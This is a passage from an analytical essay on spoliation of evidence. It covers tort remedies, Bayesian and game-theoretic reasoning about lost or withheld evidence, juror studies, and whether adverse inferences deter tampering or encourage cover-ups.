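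Usually nobody can read the lost evidence, so a judge has to infer what it said from the participants, the dates and the surviving messages. Laster's presumptions about McMahon's motives are well supported, because McMahon was exchanging private messages with his closest colleagues while planning his return, and people in that position often explain what they want. The support for the presumption that Khan communicated with Emanuel is less direct. The chats whose timers Laster listed were between McMahon and his WWE colleagues, so they would probably have shown Khan's contacts with Emanuel only if someone had mentioned them.

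A narrow presumption may still favor the person who destroyed the evidence, because the lost messages might have revealed something the opponent never suspected and so could not ask the judge to presume. This is a good reason to resolve doubts about the subject of the lost evidence against the spoliator, as Pratt did in *Armory*. It is a weaker reason to presume facts on other subjects, because the judge would then be inventing evidence.

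Some sanctions punish defiance, regardless of what the evidence contained. Maass's partial default judgment was partly such a sanction, because Morgan Stanley had repeatedly misled her court. A fine also punishes defiance, but without distorting the verdict. In *Cronick*, the appeals court upheld the fine but not the presumption.

### Suing over the loss itself

All these remedies apply within the original lawsuit. Some American states also treat spoliation as a tort, a civil wrong that lets the victim sue for damages. Those damages are meant to replace what the victim would have won with the destroyed evidence.

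A California appeals court was the first to recognize the tort of intentional spoliation, in *Smith v. Superior Court* (1984). A wheel had come off a van and hit a woman's car. The dealer that had fitted the wheel promised to keep the parts for her experts, then lost or destroyed them. She could no longer prove what had gone wrong, and the court let her sue the dealer for spoliation.

Courts in Alaska, Ohio, New Mexico, Connecticut and West Virginia also allow one party to a lawsuit to sue another for deliberately destroying evidence. Ohio's version, from *Smith v. Howard Johnson Co.* (1993), has five elements: litigation is pending or probable, the defendant knows this, the defendant willfully destroys evidence to disrupt the plaintiff's case, the destruction does disrupt the case, and it causes the plaintiff a loss. Some other states, including Montana and Alabama, allow certain claims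 against outsiders who lose evidence, such as a company that was storing a damaged machine. Most state courts that have considered whether one party can sue another for destroying evidence have refused to allow it.

California law changed with *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998). A child, Kristopher Bowyer, sued a hospital for injuries he blamed on a lack of oxygen during birth. The hospital could not find some of the records, including the strips that recorded his heartbeat during labor. His lawyers added a claim that the hospital had destroyed them on purpose and asked for punitive damages.

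The California Supreme Court rejected the claim. Justice Joyce Kennard wrote that the law generally does not let people sue over misconduct in an earlier lawsuit. A party who loses because a witness lied, for example, cannot sue the witness for damages, because one dispute could then lead to an endless series of others. Kennard also thought existing remedies were strong enough. Jurors in California may draw an adverse inference from willful suppression of evidence, a judge may impose sanctions up to judgment without trial, and destroying evidence is a crime.

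Her other main argument was that nobody could reliably measure the damage. A jury would have to guess what the heartbeat strips had shown, then guess whether they would have changed the verdict in the malpractice case. Some juries would award damages to people who would have lost anyway. Fear of such awards would also lead hospitals and businesses to keep huge quantities of useless records.

The adverse inference also requires guessing what the lost evidence would have shown. The guessing does less harm there because the factfinder weighs the missing strips alongside the doctors' testimony and the rest of the evidence, and decides the malpractice claim once. With a separate tort, a plaintiff who lost on malpractice could ask another jury to imagine a different result.

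Connecticut's Supreme Court dealt with the problem by adding a presumption to the tort. In *Rizzuto v. Davidson Ladders, Inc.* (2006), a man fell from a ladder in a Home Depot store, and the defendants destroyed the ladder before his expert could examine it. The court held that a plaintiff must show that the defendant destroyed evidence in bad faith and that the plaintiff could not make even a basic case without that evidence. The court would then presume that the plaintiff would have won with the evidence, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Plaintiffs therefore don't have the impossible task of proving what the destroyed evidence would have shown, but a plaintiff with a weak claim may receive full damages.

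*Cedars-Sinai* covered only disputes in which the victim knew, or should have known, about the lost evidence before the original case was decided. The argument that existing remedies are enough is weaker when the victim finds out afterwards, because it is then too late for a jury instruction. It is also weaker when the evidence was destroyed by an outsider who is not a party to the case. A judge cannot usefully tell jurors to hold a missing machine against a storage company that nobody is suing, and holding it against the defendant might be unfair. The California Supreme Court nevertheless refused to allow claims for intentional spoliation against outsiders in *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court* (1999), largely because the harm would be just as speculative as in claims against parties.

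## What the loss of evidence allows one to infer

A judge can infer something about a document's contents from its loss only if some contents would have made the party more likely to lose it. Suppose a company shreds a memo about a faulty brake. The shredding is some evidence that the memo was damaging if companies are more likely to shred damaging memos than helpful ones, but not if they are equally likely to shred either.

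### From the loss to the contents

Imagine 1,000 lawsuits in which one party holds a document, and half of these documents are unfavorable to the party holding them and half are favorable. Suppose parties destroy 30% of the unfavorable documents and 3% of the favorable ones. They then destroy 150 unfavorable documents and 15 favorable ones, so 91% of the destroyed documents were unfavorable. A judge who knew only that a party had destroyed its document should therefore raise the probability that it was unfavorable from 50% to 91%.

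This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

odds after the loss = odds before the loss × (chance of loss if unfavorable ÷ chance of loss if favorable)

The odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio of the two rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10, so the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. Only the ratio between the rates matters, so if parties destroyed documents a tenth as often, at rates of 3% and 0.3%, the probability would still be 0.91.

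The inference also depends on the starting odds. If only one document in ten of a certain kind is unfavorable, the same ratio of 10 raises the chance that the destroyed one was unfavorable to only 0.53. Destroying an invoice therefore deserves less suspicion than destroying a letter about the defect, unless something else suggests that the invoice mattered.

These rates are invented, and courts can't measure the real ones, because nobody counts the people who destroy evidence successfully. Judges instead estimate the ratio from the circumstances. Selective deletion like Alyssa Jones's suggests a high ratio.

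The ratio also depends on what the party feared. People delete messages to hide an affair or a tax problem as well as to win a lawsuit. In the WWE case, Nick Khan changed his message timer on the day of the Justice Department's request. That makes it more likely that his messages concerned Vince McMahon's alleged misconduct, but only slightly more likely that they concerned a sale to Endeavor. His timer change on the day McMahon called Endeavor's chief executive is better evidence about the sale. Rule 37(e)(2) reduces this problem because it requires that the intent to deprive concern the litigation.

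A party can also misjudge its own document. A frightened manager may shred a memo that would have helped in court. The judge is inferring what the manager thought of the memo, which may differ from what the memo would have shown.

### Accident and negligence

The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of loss, again starting from even odds. The rates are illustrative.

| Kind of loss | Lost if unfavorable | Lost if favorable | Chance that a lost document was unfavorable |
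|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate destruction | 30% | 3% | 0.91 |
| Accident, such as a flood | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Either of these, and the judge cannot tell which | 35% | 8% | 0.81 |
| Carelessness that is worse with unhelpful documents | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |

A flood destroys good and bad documents alike, so the loss doesn't change the chance that the missing documents were unfavorable. This is essentially why the drafters of Rule 37(e) refused the inference for negligence. They explain in their note, quoted by the discovery software company Logikcull, that courts developed the inference for parties who lost evidence on purpose to keep it out of a lawsuit. Allman (2024) agrees in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* that the inference lacks its logical "backbone" without such a motive.

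Courts had disagreed for decades about whether negligent loss of evidence supports an adverse inference. *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)* (Scheindlin and Orr, 2014) sets out both sides. In *Nation-Wide Check Corp. v. Forest Hills Distributors* (1982), the First Circuit reasoned that a party who abandons potentially useful records at least shows a belief that they would not help. But the Tenth Circuit held in 1997 that negligence does not suggest "consciousness of a weak case". By 2010 the First Circuit had moved closer to the Tenth, and wrote that negligent destruction ordinarily does not support the inference.

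The First Circuit's earlier argument has some force, because people take better care of things that help them. A contractor who knows that a signed receipt proves payment will keep it somewhere safe, but may leave an unfavorable letter in the van. If carelessness loses 10% of unfavorable documents and 5% of favorable ones, the chance that a lost document was unfavorable rises to 0.67. The drafters' claim is correct when the carelessness has nothing to do with the contents, as when a server deletes everyone's emails after 90 days. It is too strong when the careless person had read the document. Even then the inference is weak, and a judge would find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

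The argument in *Residential Funding*, that each party should bear the risk of its own carelessness, holds even if the loss of evidence reveals nothing about what the evidence contained.

Scheindlin and Orr separate the two arguments. Partly following Dropkin, they treat a party's state of mind as a "proxy" for what the missing evidence contained. The proxy is good when the destruction was deliberate, useless when it was accidental, and somewhere in between when it was negligent. But they think negligence is enough to shift the burden of proof on prejudice to the party that lost the evidence. Under their proposed rule, the opponent first shows that the party lost relevant evidence that it controlled and had a duty to preserve. The party must then prove either that the evidence would not have helped the opponent or that a satisfactory replacement exists. If the party can't do this but shows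 that it lost the evidence without fault, the opponent must prove prejudice.

Doubt about intent weakens the inference as well. The Second Circuit held in *Hoffer* that a judge may find intent on a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a party destroyed a document deliberately and a 40% chance that it did so by accident. The chance that the document was unfavorable is then 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.50, or about 0.75. If the judge tells jurors that the party acted deliberately and that they must presume the document was unfavorable, they will treat this as certain even though the judge thinks there is about a one in four chance that it is false.

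### From the contents to liability

An unfavorable document doesn't necessarily make the party liable. The memo about the brake might show that an engineer was worried, while other tests showed that the brake worked. Suppose that defendants are liable in 80% of cases where the document is unfavorable and 20% of cases where it is favorable. Before the loss, the chance of liability is 0.50. After deliberate destruction, it is 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2, or about 0.75. Even if the judge were certain that the document was unfavorable, the chance would be only 0.80.

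A 0.75 chance of liability is enough for the plaintiff to win a civil case, so the inference can properly decide a case where the other evidence is evenly balanced. A directed finding of liability goes further, because the judge orders jurors to treat the defendant as liable regardless of the other evidence. Suppose the defendant has a test report that would be five times as likely to exist if the brake was sound as if it was defective. Jurors who could weigh the report against the shredding would put the chance of liability at about 0.37 and find for the defendant, but a directed finding would require them to find the defendant liable.

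The judge in the Google Play case recognized this problem. According to Allman, the judge chose a permissive instruction over ending the case because the lawsuit would "not be decided on the basis of lost Chat Communications".

The calculation may understate the inference because it assumes that liability affects the chance of destruction only through the document's contents. A party that knows it is liable may shred a file without opening it, and the destruction is then evidence of guilt whatever the file contained. This applies better to claims of theft or fraud, where the party knows whether it did what is alleged, than to negligence, where a company may not know whether a court would call its design careless.

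### When a party stays silent

Evidence can also be missing even though nobody destroyed it, and Nance distinguishes several ways this happens. Neither side may have found the evidence, or both may have had it and thought it wasn't worth using. Only one side may have had it and kept it back, or one side may have offered it and a rule of evidence excluded it. Only deliberate withholding gives jurors a reason to suspect the party that had the evidence. When evidence is excluded, jurors who don't know about the ruling may wrongly blame the party that tried to present it.

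Economists have studied what observers should conclude when someone withholds evidence. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) developed the basic models. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, 0.5, every seller above 0.5 would show proof and get a better price. Buyers would then realize that the silent sellers were all below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now do better by showing proof too, which would bring the average of the silent sellers down to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only sellers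 at 0 have nothing to gain from showing proof, and buyers treat silence as 0.

The unraveling argument can be used to defend Pratt's direction in *Armory*. If de Lamerie still had the stones and they were anything less than the finest, he could have saved money by producing them, so his failure to produce them would suggest that they were the finest. But he might have already sold them, in which case he could not have produced them whatever their quality.

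In Dye's (1985) model, a party may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, so a party with bad evidence can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as the common reason why unraveling fails in the models that followed Dye's.

Suppose that evidence exists with probability 0.8. Of 1,000 sellers, 200 have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. The other 800 have evidence and show it only if their quality is above some threshold. The threshold must equal the value that buyers put on silence, because a seller at exactly that quality gains nothing either way. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition, adapted from Jung and Kwon (1988). Without disclosure costs it is:

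q × (average quality − t) = (1 − q) × ∫ F(x) dx, taken up to t

Here q is the probability that a seller has no evidence, t is the threshold, and F(x) is the share of sellers whose quality is below x. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the integral is t²/2. If q is 0.2, then 0.2 × (0.5 − t) = 0.8 × t²/2, so t is about 0.31.

Buyers therefore value silent sellers at 0.31, not 0. About 247 of the 800 sellers with evidence fall below the threshold and hide it, so they make up a little over half of the 447 silent sellers. Because buyers value all silent sellers equally, the hiders gain, with an average quality of only about 0.15, and sellers who never had evidence lose, with an average of 0.5.

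A court that treats every absence as the worst possible case makes the same mistake as a buyer who values silence at 0. How serious the mistake is depends on how likely the evidence is to exist:

| Probability that evidence exists | Value of silence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |

Even a 1% chance of an innocent explanation keeps the value of silence well above 0. The table also helps explain why the existence of the taser video mattered so much in *Hoffer*. Proof that a party had a document and destroyed it removes the excuse that Dye's model depends on.

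Disclosure may also be expensive or harmful, as when a design document would help a competitor. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) built models with a fixed cost of disclosure. In the example with quality from 0 to 1, suppose every seller has evidence but showing it costs 0.1. Sellers below 0.2 then keep quiet, and buyers assume that a silent seller's quality is 0.1 on average. So a party may withhold a document that is better than observers assume because showing it isn't worth the cost.

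Bertomeu and colleagues argue that outsiders usually can't see how large the cost of disclosure is, and they treat having no evidence as an infinite cost. They fitted their model to company managers' forecasts of their own earnings. Managers disclosed a substantial amount of bad news, which the classical models rule out. The estimated disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. The inference from silence is therefore weaker in practice than the simplest model implies, at least in financial markets, where nobody has ordered the managers to disclose.

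A party may also disclose only part of its evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* considers a trader with a record of past returns. Investors don't know when the record began, so the trader can leave out bad early years and pretend to have started later. A company that hands over 40 emails and implies there were no others does something similar, and the omission is less obvious than if it had handed over nothing.

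Finally, unraveling works best when buyers can adjust the price a little at a time. A jury deciding whether a defendant is liable has only two choices. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies cases in which the decision-maker has a limited number of possible actions, which may allow some withholding to survive. Suppose jurors will find for a manufacturer if they expect the quality of its product to be at least 0.4. If every manufacturer stays silent, jurors expect 0.5 and find for all of them. Good manufacturers gain nothing by producing evidence because they win anyway, and bad ones would lose the case if they produced it. Defendants are often in this position because the plaintiff usually has the burden of proof. A defendant who is already winning may have no reason to produce even a helpful document, so jurors should not assume that a withheld document was harmful.

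### Whether jurors should draw the inference

Jurors usually have to do this reasoning in an American civil trial. According to a Federal Judicial Center study that Scheindlin and Orr cite, judges gave adverse-inference instructions in 57% of cases with sanctions for lost electronic information.

Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, argues that courts should radically cut back their use of adverse inferences. He objects that these inferences are ambiguous and risk prejudicing jurors. His more important objection is that they confuse the roles of judge and jury, because they involve jurors in supervising how parties keep and prepare evidence before trial, which is the judge's job. He would have judges use other sanctions, such as an award of money or issue preclusion, which here means settling a disputed point against the party that tampered. Nance (2011), in *Evidentiary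 Foul Play*, adds dismissal and default judgment to these sanctions.

In the brake case, the judge might declare that the company knew of the defect, or make it pay the plaintiff. The jurors would then not have to work out what the shredding meant, and the company would not be punished for it twice, first by the judge and again in the verdict.

But Nance's alternatives fit the inference badly. If shredding makes it 91% likely that the memo was unfavorable, under issue preclusion the court treats a strong probability as a certainty, while a payment gives the plaintiff no more proof. Jurors who never hear about the shredding also miss a relevant fact. In a passage of his earlier essay that Allman quotes, Nance himself described suppression as creating "new evidence". That seems right, and it is a reason to let someone weigh the suppression along with the other evidence.

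Adams (2011), in *Spoliation of Electronic Evidence*, also wants judges to stop giving adverse-inference instructions as sanctions, but he would let jurors use their good sense to decide what the destruction of evidence implies. If a reasonable jury could find that a party had destroyed evidence relevant to an important issue, the judge would admit proof of the destruction, and the lawyers would argue about what it meant.

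Adams compares two rulings from 2010. In *Pension Committee v. Banc of America Securities*, Scheindlin's instruction against grossly negligent parties included a presumption that the lost evidence was relevant and favorable to the other side. In *Rimkus Consulting Group v. Cammarata*, Judge Lee Rosenthal relied on evidence of intentional destruction and told jurors only that they could draw an inference. Adams would have preferred to leave most such questions for the lawyers to argue.

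Scheindlin and Orr also trust jurors, but think they need some guidance. Their model is *Mali v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2013). The owners of a burned barn claimed on their fire insurance and said they had no photographs of the upper floor, but one of their own witnesses said she had seen one. The judge told jurors to decide whether the photograph existed, whether only the owners had it, and whether they had a satisfactory explanation for not producing it. If the insurer proved its case on these points, jurors could infer that the photograph would have hurt the owners' case, and could give that inference whatever weight they chose. The Second Circuit did not regard this as a sanction, because the jurors still decided all the facts.

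This permissive instruction suits the inference better than a presumption does, because it leaves jurors free to consider an innocent explanation, as Dye's model requires, and to decide that the photograph mattered little. Lawyers' arguments could serve the same purpose, as Adams suggests, but a judge's words carry more weight. The Sixth Circuit observed that a permissive instruction comes "dressed in the authority of the court". That authority helps if jurors tend to underrate the loss, but it is dangerous if they overrate it.

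In *Brookshire Bros. v. Aldridge* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court feared that a spoliation instruction can lead jurors to decide a case on the parties' conduct during the lawsuit instead of on the facts. It thought the risk might be even greater if jurors heard the details of the destruction. Scheindlin had expressed a similar worry in 2003, when she wrote that an adverse-inference instruction "often ends litigation" because the party subject to it can rarely overcome it. By 2014, she and Orr thought that judges had exaggerated the danger by lumping mild instructions together with harsh ones.

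They also pointed out that refusing an adverse inference instruction can be unfair. In *Simms v. Deggeller Attractions* (2013), people injured on a roller coaster sued its operators, who said one rider's hat had jammed the equipment. The injured riders replied that plenty of other customers wore hats. The park took photographs of its rides to sell to customers, but had deleted that day's photographs by the time the police and the injured riders asked for them two days later. The judge refused sanctions, partly because the riders could rely on eyewitnesses, but photographs of other customers wearing hats would have been far more convincing than an eyewitness's memory.

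### Experiments with mock jurors

*Voices From an Empty Chair* (Webster, King and Kassin, 1991) describes an experiment on how people reason about missing evidence. Fifty volunteers judged a criminal trial from a transcript in which a defence witness did not testify. The versions differed in whether the missing witness was central or peripheral to the case, and in whether the prosecutor suggested that jurors should hold the absence against the defence. The researchers measured the volunteers' opinions before and after deliberation.

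The prosecutor's comment made participants less favorable to the defense when the missing witness was central but more favorable when the witness was peripheral, perhaps because they thought the prosecutor was making too much of a trivial gap. This suggests that jurors consider how much the missing evidence mattered, as they should. But the 50 participants were spread over four versions, with only about a dozen in each if they were divided evenly, so one or two unusual participants could have affected the result.

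*Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* (Thompson, Scurich and colleagues, 2017) tested the logic of the inference more directly, in two simulated-jury experiments about a defendant accused of firing a gun. Investigators had found no gunshot residue on him. That result points to innocence only if a test would probably have found residue on someone who had fired the gun. According to Temple Law's summary, participants rated the prosecution's case as significantly weaker, and significantly fewer voted to convict, when the chance of detection was 100% than when it was 0%.

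People therefore seem to ask how likely the absence would be if the accusation were true, which is half of the calculation about the shredded memo. The comparison was easy, though, since even someone with no feel for probability can see the difference between a test that always works and one that never does. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* also distinguishes negative evidence, where a test finds nothing, from missing evidence, where the police never carried out the test. Nobody in the experiments had hidden or destroyed anything, so participants had no reason to be angry with either side.

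The Texas Supreme Court was worried about jurors' anger, and research on inadmissible evidence gives its fears some support. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) note that jurors who hear such evidence are more likely to convict, and that earlier studies found they do not disregard it when a judge tells them to. Their paper, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, set out to test four ways of helping jurors do so, including making them suspicious of the evidence and giving them a real reason to ignore it. Jurors' difficulty in disregarding evidence is a problem for Scheindlin and Orr, who say that jurors must not use the loss of evidence to punish a party unless it acted with intent to deprive. A juror who has just heard how carelessly a company treated its files may find that instruction as hard to follow as one to disregard a confession.

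None of these experiments tested an instruction about destroyed evidence, so they don't show how much weight jurors give to one. An experiment could partly answer this by giving mock jurors the same case with different instructions and explanations for the loss. If jurors reason well, a deliberate deletion should change their verdicts much more than an accidental one, and losing a central document should matter more than losing a peripheral one.

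An adverse-inference instruction does not always win the case for the party it favors. Larry Youngblood's jurors heard one and still convicted him. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, a dispute between two headset makers, a Plantronics executive had deleted an unknown number of emails and urged others to do the same. The judge told jurors in 2017 that they could presume the emails would have helped GN or hurt Plantronics. They found for Plantronics anyway, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict because the judge had excluded expert testimony that might have changed it.

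## Whether the adverse inference deters tampering

Plantronics won at trial even though jurors knew that an executive had deleted emails. A company tempted to destroy evidence may hope for the same result, or that nobody will notice the loss. Whether an adverse inference deters the company depends on how likely the court is to discover the destruction and how much worse off the company would then be than if it had kept the evidence.

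### When tampering pays

Suppose a driver sues a manufacturer over a faulty brake, and the manufacturer holds a damaging memo. If it keeps the memo, it loses the case with probability p0. If it shreds the memo and nobody finds out, it loses with a lower probability, p1. If the court finds out and draws an adverse inference, it loses with probability p2. Let D be the stake, the amount it pays if it loses, and F any extra penalty for shredding, such as a fine. The chance that the court finds out is q. The manufacturer can then expect to pay:

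- p0 × D if it keeps the memo
- (1 − q) × p1 × D + q × (p2 × D + F) if it shreds the memo

Shredding pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which means that

q < (p0 − p1) / (p2 − p1 + F/D)

Suppose the manufacturer would lose 90% of the time with the memo in evidence, 20% of the time without it, and every time if the court found out the memo had been shredded. With no extra penalty, shredding lowers the manufacturer's expected loss unless the chance of detection is above 87.5%. The threshold is this high because undetected shredding reduces the chance of losing by 70 percentage points, while detection raises it by only 10. A fine equal to the amount at stake lowers the threshold to 39%.

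The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only the chance of losing on an honest record.

| Chance of losing if it keeps the memo | Shredding pays if detection is less likely than (no fine) | The same, with a fine equal to the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 17% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 44% |

An adverse inference therefore deters tampering reasonably well only when a party has a good case. A party certain to lose anyway risks nothing by tampering unless there is an extra penalty.

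An inference that is no harsher than the evidence justifies can deter even less. In the earlier brake memo example, correct reasoning put the chance of liability after deliberate shredding at 75%. A manufacturer with a 90% chance of losing if the court saw the memo would be better off shredding it, even if the court were sure to find out, because the court would treat it as an average shredded memo when it was much worse. To deter that manufacturer, a judge has to sacrifice accuracy by presuming more than the shredding proves, or add a separate penalty.

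The calculation assumes that the manufacturer cares only about the average amount it will pay. It leaves out prison, reputation and the fact that many people would keep the memo because they think shredding it is wrong.

### How often courts impose sanctions

Nobody knows the real chance of detection, because successful tampering leaves no record. Many judges and lawyers believe that tampering is rampant. In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico examined the studies behind this belief and doubted that they supported it. Researchers can count how often one party accuses another of tampering more easily than they can count the tampering itself.

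The best count of spoliation motions comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Lee (2011), in *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, searched the records of 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008. A party had filed such a motion in 209 of them, or roughly one in 630. Lee thought the search had found most of the motions, but added that even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 1.5% of cases would have one.

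The spoliation cases were unusually hard-fought, with 16.5% ending at trial, compared with 0.6% of civil cases in general. Spoliation first came up an average of 513 days into the case, about twice as long as the average civil case lasts. Most lawsuits are therefore over before anyone would normally raise the subject, so a party that tampers and then settles early may go unnoticed.

An accusation of spoliation often doesn't lead to a sanction. A party had specifically asked for sanctions in 153 of the 209 cases. Judges granted the request in 27 cases and denied it in 68, so they granted 28% of the requests they ruled on. For electronic information, they granted 34% (20 of 58). The adverse-inference instruction was the most common sanction, but the numbers are small. The 57% that Scheindlin and Orr cite for electronic cases represents 13 of 23 cases. A judge entered a default judgment in only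 one case.

Other counts give different rates, mainly because they cover different cases. Lee compares his results with those of Willoughby and colleagues, who found that judges granted 57% of motions for sanctions over electronic discovery. That study used published decisions, and judges may be more likely to publish a decision that imposes sanctions than a routine refusal.

Sanctions seem to have become harder to get since the 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e). Logikcull reports that judges granted, at least in part, 23% of spoliation motions in 2007, 63% in 2014 and 36% in 2018. According to Logikcull's *The End of Sanctions?*, judges wholly or partly refused the severest measures in about four out of five cases between 2016 and 2018. The company sells software that lets businesses handle discovery themselves, so it has an interest in telling them that the risk of sanctions has fallen. But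 the amendment ruled out severe measures for negligence, so one would expect a fall.

Spoliation disputes continue. Cimplifi's *Know When to Hold Em* (2025) cites a count of 326 cases with such disputes in 2024 and more than 250 in 2025 before its publication.

These figures help to show how low q may be, though none of them is q itself. Suppose the driver notices the missing memo half the time, files a motion in half of those cases and wins 28% of the motions. The chance of a sanction is then 7%, and a fine would have to be more than nine times the stake to deter the manufacturer. The 28% is probably too low for a guilty party, since some of the parties in Lee's study must have been innocent or merely careless. But even if judges granted every motion against a guilty party, the chance would be only 25%, and the fine would still have to be twice the stake.

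Low rates do not prove that sanctions have no effect. Lee points out that a small chance of a severe sanction may rationally change what people do, and that each type of dispute over electronic information adds about 10% to a party's costs, whoever wins. In several cases a party filed its motion shortly before a settlement, perhaps to improve its bargaining position. The sanctions in the WWE case must have improved the shareholders' position. Companies also show some sign of responding. When Logikcull surveyed the audience of an online seminar about the amended rule, 30% said they had already changed how they handled discovery and another 44% planned to. But the audience was self-selected, and people who attend seminars on preserving evidence are not the people most likely to destroy it.

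### Covering up the cover-up

The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a tamperer can lower it. The manufacturer might delete the log that shows who last opened the memo, or persuade the employee who ran the shredder to keep quiet. If the stake is $1 million and there is no fine, the manufacturer gains $8,000 for each percentage point it takes off the chance of detection. A $1 million fine for shredding raises that gain to $18,000. The fine makes shredding less attractive, but a manufacturer that shreds anyway gains more than twice as much from hiding it.

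Punishing a violation discourages people from committing it, but encourages those who still commit it to cover it up. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, bases a theory of law enforcement on this effect, and uses the title term for anything violators do to escape detection, including tampering. A legislature can punish the cover-up too, but that gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. In *Coleman v. Morgan Stanley*, for example, the bank failed to produce documents about its own failure to produce documents.

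Sanchirico argues that once the law can identify and punish a given layer of concealment, violators can identify it too and will try to hide it, as they would anything else that carries a penalty. He does not claim that people usually plan a fourth or fifth layer.

Sanchirico uses an example to show why a heavy fine on every layer may not solve the problem. Suppose the fine is the same for destroying documents and for hiding the destruction, and the legislature raises it from $400,000 to $1 million. Each percentage point in the chance of a fine now adds $10,000 to the expected fine, up from $4,000. Suppose also that spending another $1,000 on hiding the destruction lowers the chance of a fine for the destruction by two points and raises the chance of a fine for the hiding by one. The higher fine raises the benefit of that spending by $12,000 and its cost by only $6,000, so it encourages more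 hiding.

The result holds only if hiding something is more likely to prevent a fine than to cause one. Sanchirico argues that this is usually true, because otherwise the violator would not have hidden anything.

In theory, a legislature could discourage every layer of cover-up by punishing each more heavily than the last. If the fine for the first layer were $400,000, the fine for the second might need to be $1 million and the third $1.6 million. But courts would have to distinguish a cover-up of a cover-up from an ordinary one, and the defendant would have a strong incentive to obscure the difference.

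Actual penalties tend to fall with each layer of obstruction. Sanchirico calculates that under the federal sentencing guidelines as they stood in 2005, a typical first offender would get about 18 months for obstruction and six more for obstructing the obstruction case, with apparently nothing extra for a third layer. The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then lied to her trial jury about having lied. Prosecutors never charged her over the second lie, but they asked the judge to take it into account and impose two years and nine months. She received a year and a day.

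### Why adverse inferences may make this worse

Sanchirico calls the adverse inference a "piggyback" sanction because it makes the existing penalty more likely rather than adding a new one. He also applies the term to burden shifting, presumed facts, and a regulator's policy of investigating a company harder after finding signs of obstruction.

Piggyback sanctions produce the falling penalties that he thinks encourage concealment. In one of his examples, the penalty for a first cover-up is $500,000. If a court catches the offender hiding that cover-up, it only raises the chance of the penalty from 50% to 90%, which adds 40% of $500,000, or $200,000, to the expected penalty. So the offender avoids a $500,000 penalty if the hiding succeeds, and faces only $200,000 more in expected penalties if it is discovered.

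The same reasoning applies to the brake memo. Detection raises the manufacturer's chance of losing from 90% to 100%, which costs it $100,000 on a $1 million claim. Even the harshest presumption can't cost the manufacturer more than the liability it is trying to escape. Sanchirico concludes that such sanctions, taken as a whole, induce detection avoidance instead of deterring it.

This conclusion is stronger than Sanchirico's argument supports. He acknowledges that the layers of a cover-up are complements, so each makes the others more useful. A company that shredded nothing has no shredding log to delete, so a penalty that stops some companies from shredding also stops them from hiding it. This works against the incentive for the remaining shredders to hide more, and Sanchirico says that either effect may be larger. He then sets this aside for most of the article, including the part on adverse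 inferences. That is reasonable when he compares sanctions with another policy that also reduces shredding, because both policies have the same benefit, but not when he claims that adverse inferences increase avoidance overall.

The article also contains no data on whether tampering rises or falls when courts draw adverse inferences more readily. It does establish that the inference is a limited penalty and that making it harsher gives the remaining tamperers more to hide.

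### Making tampering less productive

Sanchirico's alternative is to design procedure so that tampering is less effective, much as a bank buys a steel vault instead of relying on the punishment for robbery. Suppose a company faces a $1 million sanction and can spend $11,000 on tampering to lower its chance of detection by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $100,000, so the company tampers. If better procedure means the same tampering lowers the chance by only one point, the benefit falls to $10,000 and the company doesn't tamper. The expected cost of the original violation then rises by $89,000, the net amount that tampering would have saved. Because this approach adds no penalty for tampering, it gives the company no new reason to hide it.

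Making detection harder to avoid isn't enough, because people may respond by putting more effort into avoiding it. Suppose investigators question one more witness, whose honest answers would raise the chance of a $100,000 sanction by ten percentage points. If $5,000 of coaching would fully offset that increase, the company will pay for it to avoid $10,000 in expected sanctions, and the extra interview will achieve nothing. Enforcement has to be designed so that each additional dollar or hour spent on avoiding detection is less effective.

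Courts and investigators already do this in two ways. One exploits the limits of memory. A lying witness has to answer questions they haven't seen in advance and remember every improvised answer to avoid contradicting it later. The lawyer can use notes and software that checks for inconsistencies, focus on whatever the witness seems unsure about, and hand over to a colleague when tired. An honest witness also finds this difficult, but has less to keep track of.

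The other method exploits mistrust among the people involved. Most large cover-ups need several people, and prosecutors offer leniency to whoever talks first. Rewards for informants and protection for whistleblowers also encourage people to talk. Shredding a memo is less useful if an employee may have secretly kept a copy to bargain with. Kara Voorhies's disclosures about the Signal chats had a similar effect in the FEMA case.

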